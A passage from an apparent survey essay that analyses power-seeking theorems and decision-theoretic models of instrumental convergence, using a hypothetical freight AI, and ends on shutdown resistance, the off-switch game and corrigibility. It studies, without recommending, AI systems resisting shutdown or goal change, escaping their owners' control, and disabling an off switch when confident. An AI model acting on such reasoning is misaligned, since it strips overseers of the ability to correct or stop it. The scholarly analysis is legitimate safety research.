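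The result applies to every lasting state, not only to shutdown. With nine lines of business, the freight AI avoids shutdown 90% of the time, but it avoids settling on parcels just as often. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could stand idle for ever in the centre of a room. The robot tends not to stay on that exact spot, though it may pass over it. Shutdown is different only because the robot can't pass through it and come out again. In the theorem, shutdown is one option among many, so the result does not show that agents have any special aversion to it.

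Optimal agents do not always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the agent is optimal and knows exactly what each action will do. Turner and colleagues point out that their definition of power therefore implies that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because there is always some policy that picks the winning ticket. They suggest an alternative measure that counts only policies the agent knows about. If there are five lasting states with uniform random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2 on this measure, one that can find three of the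 states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6.

Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such models describe a "wise fool", clever enough to disempower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so. This objection is not entirely fair, because a reward function can represent an agent that cares about people. It is stronger against the next assumption, which gives an agent that has understood those reasons no more weight than one that has not.

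That assumption is that every permutation of a goal counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we know something about what an AI will want. But they think it may be hard to choose a reward function that does not encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this needs an argument, and that the question is what AI systems will do given designers' likely choices, rather than what they would do if nobody used any judgement in designing them.

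The model also contains no human who responds to the agent. The board appears, if at all, as a fixed part of the environment, and shutdown is just a state the AI can end up in. Models that include a human who can press the switch address this directly. Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek POWER take power away from others. But they conjecture that, with γ near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Tarsney, who develops a more general framework, thinks that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment can give only limited support to the convergence thesis.

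### Taking resources from places an agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that does not involve counting goals. In it, the universe is divided into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each of them, and more resources in a region let it do more there. It values the final state of each region separately and chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects the total.

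Their main concept is a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there does not interfere with its best plan elsewhere, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
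- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every optimal plan takes some.
- This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as it cares less than it stands to gain elsewhere.

Suppose the freight AI can achieve a value of 100 without drawing on a nearby town, and 108 by drawing on it. By the third theorem, it will take something from the town unless the difference between the best and worst things that could happen there is worth at least 8 to it. The theorem does not determine how much it will take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explore this with a toy universe made of bits, each 0 or 1, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit for energy and use the energy to change another bit. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it does not care about. If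 it does care about a region, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns the other 0s or turns them into 1s. Both outcomes would be bad for any inhabitants who wanted their bits left as they were.

This model's results hold for any goal that meets the stated conditions, so they don't require the equal weighting of goals that Turner and colleagues use. But the model assumes that the agent values regions separately, that extra resources are never a burden, and that the agent cares little or nothing about the region where people live. It still assumes that the agent can always find the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it may be of little use for predicting which plans a limited agent would find. They also find self-preservation awkward to model because their agent stands outside the universe it acts on.

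Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from how the agent weighs one region against another, not from instrumental convergence. That seems right, since an AI that cared enough about the town would leave it alone or try to improve it. But the model does give a reason to doubt that AI would ignore us because resources are so plentiful in space. An agent that can get resources both in space and on Earth has no reason to stop at one, unless it would lose more than it gained by taking those on Earth. The model also gives a reason to doubt that AI would prefer to trade with people, since the agent would trade only as long as trading brought in more than taking by force.

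### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it chooses from the first set, some swap within the setting would make it choose from the second. If *n* such swaps exist and they never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many permutations of the setting lead to the second set as to the first. For the freight AI choosing between shutdown and *k* lines of business, *n* is *k*.

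A procedure can be retargetable without being intelligent. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks the fatal option only if the number is 1. A procedure that picks the fatal option whatever its setting is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so none of the reward changes they considered could send it elsewhere. A better algorithm can stay and collect a key or go further and find a sword. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the values of the key and sword will make it leave. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, which would make the resulting agents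 more inclined to seek power. In 2022, they thought reinforcement learning agents were safe because the agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, but this becomes less reassuring as agents improve.

Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't require the agent to be optimal, but it adds an assumption about what the agent's goals concern. Suppose the player has five possible first moves, and only climbing down the ladder saves its life. If its goals concern where it ends up, most of them favour climbing down. If its goals concern the moves themselves, the same mathematics gives the opposite prediction, because four times as many permutations of those goals favour a fatal move as favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are less worrying for agents that care about actions and not outcomes, though they think such agents would be less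 useful.

### Agents shaped by training

AI developers do not pick reward functions at random, and training rules many of them out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to take this into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, and that the agent is equally likely to end up with any goal that would have made its behaviour in training optimal. They call the set of these goals the *training-compatible goal set*.

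The goals that fit an agent's training can include some the developers did not intend. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Either way, it can never return to any state it saw in training. Suppose its goal favours shutdown, and we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other new state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. The swapped goal fits the training just as well, because both states are new. It also favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly. If there are *n* such states and the agent cares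 enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make it avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

This relaxes the assumption that the agent could have any goal, but the proof still weights goals equally in new situations. It lets rewards in those situations vary freely, so training provides no information about what the agent wants there. Under this assumption, an AI that had accepted shutdown a thousand times in training would be no more likely to accept it in a new situation. This is hard to reconcile with CoinRun, where the agent kept pursuing a simple but wrong goal it had learned in training after the coin moved. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal and the complete break from training among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

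### Turner's later doubts

Turner has since criticized arguments that count possible goals. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, regrets spending thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems and says the two papers are about "irrelevant counting arguments". The theorems still hold in their models, and Turner still likes the mathematics, but questions using the theorems to predict what training will produce.

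One problem Turner describes is that the early work treated reward as what a trained agent wants, rather than just as the score that shapes its behaviour in training. Turner thinks the 2022 paper makes this mistake less badly than the first paper and is more likely to apply to real agents.

The other problem is that we can't tell which result of training is likely by counting the possible results. Turner quotes an example about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 practice sums. There are 100 million possible sums, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. In practice such networks do generalise to new sums, although someone counting functions would expect them to fail. Training clearly makes some functions more likely than others, and it may do the same for goals.

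Turner was mainly attacking the argument that ordinary language-model training will produce AI that schemes against its developers. In the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader objected that the best-known defenders of that argument don't count functions. Turner answered that if they count settings of the network's parameters, nobody understands those settings well enough to do the count. Another reader asked about training a capable system for a very long time on rewarded outcomes, until it learns to pursue goals in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because people who train for agency may well get it. Turner's criticism therefore doesn't show that AI agents in general are safe, least of all those that developers deliberately train to act on their own.

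### Does avoiding shutdown amount to taking control?

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that they are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't turn off an AI that was already trying to disempower us, but not why it was trying to. The technical notion of POWER doesn't supply that explanation, because an agent that only wants to help people or save the whales can also have a lot of it. Even an agent that wants to keep its options open might prefer to leave people in charge of their lives because, as Gallow has argued, disempowering them could remove options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

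A defender can reply that the claim about principals doesn't require catastrophe, since a freight AI that could reliably prevent shutdown would already have taken some control from the board. This reply is reasonable, but the AI still needs a way to stop the board. If the model includes an action that reliably blocks shutdown and has no lasting downside, then by the same count, most goals favour it. If there is no such action, the board can shut the AI down whatever the AI prefers. The theorems therefore depend on the Opportunity premise but don't establish it. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that AI would disempower humanity, though they are more relevant to whether it would resist its principals.

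### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would be hard to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the AI can move around in freely but never leave. Thorstad calls this network Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. With nine lines of business outside and 91 states in Dreamland, a far-sighted AI with independent random rewards would have only a 9% chance of staying out.

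Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive choices. They can accept the result, in which case power-seeking has an easy technical fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated AI would realise that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states, which the original argument depended on, no longer matters.

The second choice is better for defenders than Thorstad allows. They can count the outcomes that the AI's goals distinguish, rather than counting states. An AI that cares about freight will value all 91 states in Dreamland equally, because nothing gets delivered in any of them. Those states then count as one outcome, and the AI stays out 90% of the time, just as it avoided shutdown before. On this view, Dreamland would probably not work as a safety measure for such an AI.

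However, the reply requires defenders to say what the AI's goals are sensitive to before they start counting. An AI that cared a great deal about which sheep it counted might go into Dreamland and stay there. This example and the *Montezuma's Revenge* player, which died because its goals concerned its moves, both show that the theorems need stronger assumptions about what an AI wants than they appeared to.

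### Whether an agent could easily have had other goals

Thorstad's remaining objection is the strongest. An AI that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most permutations of its goals would lead it to keep running. Those permutations are relevant only if the AI could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the values produces someone who mildly enjoys robbery and thinks that helping is terrible. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 permutations give a crime the highest value. But adding crimes to the list does not make Thorstad more likely to commit one, because people do not acquire their values by shuffling them. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent AI with imperfect training could also reliably learn that shutting down is better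 than disempowering humanity.

Defenders can answer that developers have much less insight into what an AI has learned than we have into other people. CoinRun shows that training can leave open which goals an AI learns, without anyone noticing until circumstances change. If we have no idea which of the possible goals the AI has, it may seem reasonable to treat them all as equally likely, as Krakovna and Kramar do.

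But not knowing which goal an AI has doesn't make every goal equally likely. Of the six permutations in the table, two favour shutdown. If training made each of those two 20 times as likely as each of the other four, the AI would accept shutdown about 91% of the time (40/44). If training instead made each of the other four 20 times as likely as each of those two, the AI would accept shutdown only about 2% of the time (2/82). The theorem holds in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which to expect.

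The theorems do give developers reason to doubt that an AI will accept shutdown unless it has a special reason to resist. If mistakes in training distribute an AI's goals more or less at random over outcomes that matter to it, most of those mistakes will produce an AI that prefers to keep running. This counting argument does not apply if training makes willingness to shut down a stable part of what the AI learns, so that it survives mistakes about other things.

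## What decision theory predicts about an agent with unknown goals

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that collect rewards in a Markov decision process. Gallow and Tarsney ask more generally what we can predict about an agent's choices if we know only that it is instrumentally rational, meaning that it chooses whatever best serves its goals. Their question is about what the agent will choose, not what would be useful to it. Both represent our ignorance of the agent's goals by treating them as random, and both assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney concludes that it contains a non-trivial grain of truth. Much of this disagreement comes from a technical choice about what counts as an outcome.

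### Random desires

Gallow models an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible world. A world is a complete history of everything that happens, from the beginning to the end of time. A higher utility means that the history would better satisfy the agent's desires if it were the real one. An act gives each world some probability, and the agent prefers the act with the highest expected utility.

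Suppose that leasing a northern warehouse gives the freight AI a 60% chance of a future in which the company serves the north, and leasing a southern one gives it a 30% chance. An agent that values every northern future at 1 and every other future at 0 prefers the northern lease, which has an expected value of 0.6 compared with 0.3 for the southern one. An agent with the opposite values prefers the southern lease, with an expected value of 0.7 compared with 0.4. Replacing 1 and 0 with any other two numbers in the same order gives the same preferences, so infinitely many desires favour each lease. The same construction works for any two acts with different expected consequences, because each act makes some set of worlds more probable than the other act does.

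When an agent has several options, whether one act can be better than all the others depends on how much detail the possible worlds include. Suppose an agent can either choose any world for certain or gamble and get one at random. If the worlds leave out how the agent chose, the gamble can't be better than every certain act, because the agent could simply choose its favourite world. If the worlds include how it chose, an agent that enjoys not knowing the future may prefer to gamble. Gallow calls the first kind of decision *small world* and the second *grand world*, and argues that real decisions are grand world decisions. For example, an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might also dislike interrupting its calculations, which could be a reason not to turn on humanity that a small world model leaves out. In a grand world decision, every available act is the single best one for infinitely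 many desires.

To get probabilities, Gallow makes three assumptions. First, how much we expect the agent to like a world is the same for every world. Second, the agent is as likely to like a world more than average as to like it less than average by the same amount. Third, learning how much it likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another. Every set of desires then has an equally likely mirror image, in which whatever the agent liked more than average, it likes less than average by the same amount. If the agent prefers act A to act B, its mirror image prefers B to A. So for any two acts, however elaborate, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. A freight AI with random desires and only two options, taking over the company and delivering parcels, would have a 50% chance of taking over.

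### The three biases

With three or more options, some acts can be more likely than others to be the best. An act with a certain outcome is worth whatever value the agent places on that outcome, which might be very high or very low. An act with many possible outcomes is worth an average of them, and when desires are random, the good and bad outcomes tend to cancel out. The act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. This is Gallow's first bias, towards acts that leave less to chance.

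Suppose the value of each world is an independent draw from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). The spread in an act's expected utility is then proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where the *p*s are the probabilities that the act gives to different worlds. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, 0.71 for an act with two equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for an act with four. An agent offered these three acts would choose them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, respectively, which matches an illustration in Gallow's paper. However strong this bias is, each act in a grand world decision has at least a 25% chance of being chosen when there are three acts, and at least 12.5% when there are four.

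A larger bias appears when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose it sees a different prize each day for ten days, and each day it can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. One plan takes the first prize, and nine plans begin by waiting. If the agent knows the outcome of each plan, and random desires make each plan equally likely to be best, it waits on the first day 90% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should commit to a whole plan at the start or predict its own later choices and take them as given. Gallow finds that both views produce a bias towards having more choices later. An agent that commits to a plan has more plans that begin by waiting than plans that take the first prize, and an agent that predicts its choices compares today's prize with the best of all the later ones.

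The remaining bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires in a way that would make it choose *a*. It may care about whether its desires change as well as about what it gets. There are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the agent's values for these results are independent draws from the same distribution, each result is best a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time. In this example, the bias is an instance of the bias towards having more choices later, since changing its desires would leave the agent with one fewer option. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list for which Gallow finds a bias, and it is the item that *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes.

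### Survival, resources and enhancement

Gallow finds no similar bias towards staying alive, acquiring resources, improving technology or improving one's own cognition. An agent that wants more choices need not want to survive, as a version of Russian roulette shows. The agent can stop and be safe, or play and run a one-in-six risk of death, and each time it survives it gets the same choice again. Most of its plans begin with playing. Even if the game lasts at most two rounds, an agent whose values for the possible results are drawn independently from the same normal distribution plays at least once about 64% of the time.

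The bias against chance does not favour the items on Bostrom's list either. An agent that enhances its cognition can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards, so enhancement may leave more to chance. Keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may also make the future less predictable than ending its life. Gallow is equally cautious about the idea that an agent would remove people to make the world more predictable. Such a plan would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict, and a world without people might also offer the agent fewer choices.

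A reader of Gallow's draft objected that more control over the future is valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would acquire control early and use it later. Gallow replied that one bias favors acquiring control, because more plans begin that way, while another disfavors it, because those plans leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger.

A simple case shows that either can. Suppose the freight AI has two plans that use its present software and three that begin with an upgrade. If the outcome of every plan is certain, it upgrades 60% of the time. Suppose instead that each upgraded plan could lead to any of a huge number of unrelated outcomes. Their values average out to almost exactly the mean, so the AI upgrades only if both plans that use its present software are worse than the mean, which happens 25% of the time.

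### If the agent values similar worlds similarly

The main objection to this model is that it assumes learning how an agent values one world tells us nothing about how it values another. We would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. For example, an AI that likes a future with 1,000 parcels delivered on time will almost certainly like one with 1,001.

Gallow answers doubts about the distribution of desires by asking critics which distribution they would use instead. Gallow tried to be charitable to the convergence thesis by choosing the most natural distribution that fits the orthogonality thesis. That question is a fair challenge to Bostrom, who does not specify a distribution, but it does not defend all of the results equally well.

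The even split between any two acts can survive the objection, because it requires only that mirror-image desires be equally likely. That is possible even if the agent values similar worlds similarly. The bias against chance is more vulnerable, because the values of similar outcomes do not cancel out. If an upgrade could go in countless ways that differ only in details the AI hardly cares about, the AI would treat it almost like a plan whose outcome is certain, and the chance of upgrading would return to about 60%. The bias towards later choices weakens if those choices are very similar. In the game with ten prizes, an agent that sees the last nine as nearly identical waits only about half the time.

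### Decision trees and lotteries

Tarsney describes the agent's situation as a decision tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and a final outcome at the end of each path. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice point, and may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent at a given position in the tree can choose from a set of lotteries, and it has more power if that set covers a wider range.

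Tarsney assumes less about random goals in this model than Gallow does. The model requires that swapping the utilities of different outcomes never change how likely a utility function is, that every range of utility functions have a nonzero probability, and that the agent prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities don't have to be independent or follow any particular distribution.

Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of positions. Each concerns how an agent with random goals chooses between two positions, and each must hold for every distribution of goals that meets the requirements above.

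- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one.
- **Strict:** the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Absolute:** the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

### What an agent would risk for more power

Suppose the freight company can specialise in road, rail or air. The AI can choose between road and rail if it holds a junior position, and among all three if it holds a senior one. The senior position offers every lottery that the junior one does and some others, a relation that Tarsney calls *inclusion*. A third of random agents like air best, so they choose the senior position. The others do equally well in either position and choose at random. Agents therefore choose the senior position two thirds of the time, which makes the convergence strict but not absolute. Only the agents that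 like air best would risk anything to get promoted.

Now suppose neither position gives the AI complete control. In the junior position, it can give any one outcome a 40% chance and the other two 30% each, while in the senior position it can give any one outcome an 80% chance and the other two 10% each. The senior set of lotteries extends beyond the junior set in every direction, which Tarsney calls *interiority*. Let the AI's favourite outcome be worth 1, its least favourite 0, and the other one *m*. The junior position is worth 0.4 + 0.3*m* and the senior position 0.8 + 0.1*m*, which is higher for any *m* from 0 to 1. Every agent that is not indifferent between all three outcomes therefore chooses the senior position, so the convergence is absolute.

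Each of these agents would also accept some risk to get promoted. Suppose an attempt fails with probability *p*, and failure brings about the agent's least favourite outcome. The attempt is then worth (1 − *p*)(0.8 + 0.1*m*). An agent that cares only about its favourite outcome (*m* = 0) will try if the risk of failure is below 50%. An agent that likes its top two outcomes equally (*m* = 1) will try only if the risk is below about 22%. If the three utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, *m* is also uniform between 0 and 1, so all agents accept a 20% risk, about 70% accept a 30% risk, and a third accept a 40% risk.

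Tarsney leaves calculations like these to future research, and considers the most interesting cases to be those in which an agent has only a limited chance of gaining power and would be much worse off if it tried and failed. As the calculation above shows, these cases are difficult because the answer depends on how the agent values its second-best outcome as well as on how much power it stands to gain.

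### Power without the same options

Inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore considers two broader notions of power, based on how much the agent can influence outcomes, regardless of which outcomes those are.

In *permuted inclusion*, the larger set of lotteries contains a copy of the smaller one with the outcomes relabelled. Suppose position A gives the AI a single lottery, with chances of 1/2 for road, 1/3 for rail and 1/6 for air. Position B lets it choose between two lotteries, whose chances in the same order are (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels "road" and "rail" turns A's lottery into the first one in B, so B gives the AI more power by this definition. But an agent chooses A if it prefers road to rail and B if it prefers rail to road, so random agents are no more likely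 to choose B than A, despite B's extra option.

In *permuted interiority*, the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set and extends beyond it in every direction. A random agent is equally likely to prefer the smaller set or its copy. Because the options surrounding the copy let an agent do slightly better than the copy alone, some agents that narrowly preferred the smaller set to its copy will choose the larger set. A random agent is therefore more likely to prefer the larger set overall.

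| Notion of power | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Everything in a relabelled copy of the other's range, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A range that extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

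Tarsney uses the first two notions to defend some of the usual examples of convergent goals. A dead agent has only one lottery, the result of doing nothing. A living agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information never takes a lottery away, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This is close to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority if they make the agent better at getting whatever it wants. Tarsney acknowledges that these arguments are idealised, especially the one about resources.

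### Why no ranking covers every choice

Some kinds of power are hard to compare. Suppose the freight AI can have either a veto or a vote. The veto lets it rule out one of the three outcomes, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each. The vote lets it raise one outcome's chance to 60%, leaving the other two with 20% each.

An agent that is easy to please, with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, values the veto at 1 and the vote at 0.8, so it prefers the veto. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0, prefers the vote, which it values at 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the veto. Tarsney's assumptions allow nearly all random agents to be easy to please, or nearly all of them to be hard to please. So we can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose, and no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent.

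A numerical measure of power does not avoid this problem. Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over all possible sets of outcomes, the highest probability that an agent could give to each set. The veto scores about 0.69 and the vote 0.65, but hard-to-please agents still choose the vote. We can make a prediction if we assume more about the agent's goals. For example, if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, a randomly drawn agent chooses the veto with probability two thirds. But ignorance of the agent's goals does not justify that assumption.

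### When near-absolute power is available

An agent has *absolute power* if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. It can then always get its favourite outcome, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney points out that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Vetoes and votes are hard to compare, but this matters much less when one option gives the agent nearly everything it could get from either.

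Suppose the freight AI could give any of the three outcomes a 99% chance, leaving 0.5% for each of the others. Starting from the junior position with its 40% chances, an agent that cares only about its favourite outcome would accept up to about a 60% risk of failure. An agent that likes two outcomes equally would accept up to about 30%. An agent whose present position was already worth 0.9 to it would accept no more than about 10%, because it would have little to gain and a lot to lose.

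For this reason, Tarsney expects convergence to be most informative about AI agents with a good chance of achieving near-absolute power, unless they could expect to do very well without it or seeking it would have serious downsides. Convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world where many agents compete and even the strongest cannot hope to come close to absolute power. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the Opportunity premise.

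### Why the two models disagree

In Tarsney's model, a living agent that does nothing gets the same outcomes as a dead one, so dying can only remove options. In Gallow's model, however, a history in which the board switches off the freight AI differs from one in which the AI stays on and does nothing, even if the same parcels arrive, so an AI with random desires might prefer either.

This difference affects most of the results in the table. If an outcome includes everything about how it came about, two positions never lead to the same outcome. Neither can then offer every outcome the other does, so inclusion and interiority never apply. Permuted interiority does not apply either, because it requires a position from which every outcome is possible. Permuted inclusion can still apply, but in general it gives only weak convergence. Tarsney's strongest results therefore require an agent that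 does not care how an outcome comes about.

Tarsney also discusses agents that care about seeking power itself, such as one that is averse to it. Absolute convergence would fail for them, because any agent might have a strong enough aversion. But if we know nothing about an agent's attitudes, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so it might still be more likely than not to seek power. If we give each random agent an attitude to being promoted, with a value drawn uniformly from −0.5 to +0.5, about 80% would still choose the senior position with its 80% chances over the junior one. If the values range from −5 to +5, only about 53% would. The tendency remains, but we can infer little from it about agents that care much more about how they act than about what happens to freight.

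Gallow and Tarsney also differ about how likely power-seeking must be to matter. Gallow stresses that an option can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. Tarsney thinks a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Whether the chance is anywhere near that high depends on what share of the agent's plans involve taking power. We can't get that share from either model, and Gallow sees no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face.

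### An agent that has owners

Both models give an AI's owners some reason for concern, but neither implies that the AI will usually try to control them. The most relevant bias in Gallow's model is the one towards preserving desires, because an AI that wants to keep its goals may not let its owners shut it down to change them. But the owners may also help the AI get what it wants, and Gallow does not claim that this bias outweighs the others in a realistic decision.

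In Tarsney's model, whether an AI would tend to escape its owners' control depends on what it would lose by escaping. The freight AI might gain the ability to spend money without approval, but lose the help of directors who can sign contracts, borrow from banks and defend the company in court. Staying and escaping would then each give it options the other lacked, and convergence might not predict which it would choose. If the AI could do all those things without the directors, and they could only get in its way, escaping would come much closer to keeping all its existing options and adding new ones.

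The AI's power also depends on how willing its owners are to defer to it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings without taking any away from the others. Similarly, a board that approved everything the freight AI proposed would give it great power, and the AI would have little to gain by overthrowing the board. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not defer to each other. If the board starts refusing proposals, the AI therefore has a new reason to want control over the board.

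## Resistance to shutdown and to changes of goal

A principal's most direct powers over an AI are to switch it off and to change its goals. If capable agents tend to seek power, these are the first powers they would have reason to resist. The best-known illustration is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee for its owner. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, even though it has no survival instinct and no interest in power.

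The owner chose this goal, but the conflict still arises because the owner also cares about things the goal leaves out. If the robot is about to roll over the cat, the owner will try to switch it off. Under the robot's goal, being switched off matters only because it could prevent the coffee from arriving.

This argument does not depend on what random goals have in common, so Gallow's doubts about convergence don't affect it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent early makes it achieve less, as a matter of logic. But this shows only that the robot would lose something by being shut down, not that it would gain more than it lost by resisting. The size of the loss also depends on the goal. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes, survival is useful to the coffee robot only until it has fetched the coffee,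 whereas an agent with a broader goal would have reasons to survive for much longer.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* what could give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can switch itself off, act without giving its owner a chance to intervene, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the owner, but it is uncertain what that is.

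Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. An owner who never errs will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting at once, and the difference is the expected loss the owner prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to an owner who never errs, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare this to the value of free information, since the robot learns from the owner's decision whether the action is good.

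Real owners make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4.

Now suppose the robot studies its owner until it is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot defers only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good defers only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain has no reason to defer, because deferring is only as good as acting at once if the owner never errs, and worse otherwise. This depends on how confident the robot is, not on whether it is right, so a confidently mistaken robot would disable its switch in the belief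 that this was good for the owner.

Deferring also makes sense only if the owner's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the robot expected the owner to decide by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, half of the 2 it would get by acting, so it would do better to act. This is why a robot that treats its owner as part of the environment, like the weather, doesn't defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an owner who makes mistakes more often when less is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the owner errs 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. A robot that was 60% confident would defer on the important question and act alone on the minor one. People often delegate similarly, but here the robot decides which questions are minor.

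Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. But a very capable AI might come to judge its board of directors, like the toddler, unfit to decide whether to switch it off. Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI less certain of what people want, but that would also make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

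The game also assumes that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what the owner wants, and then decide for itself. More fundamentally, the robot in the game already wants what is best for the owner, whereas a robot that only wants coffee learns nothing it can use from the owner's decision to switch it off.

### Corrigibility

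Nate Soares and colleagues took up the case of an AI whose goals are wrong in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. They wanted AI that would cooperate with correction even though its goals gave it reasons not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible AI:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
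- tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break;
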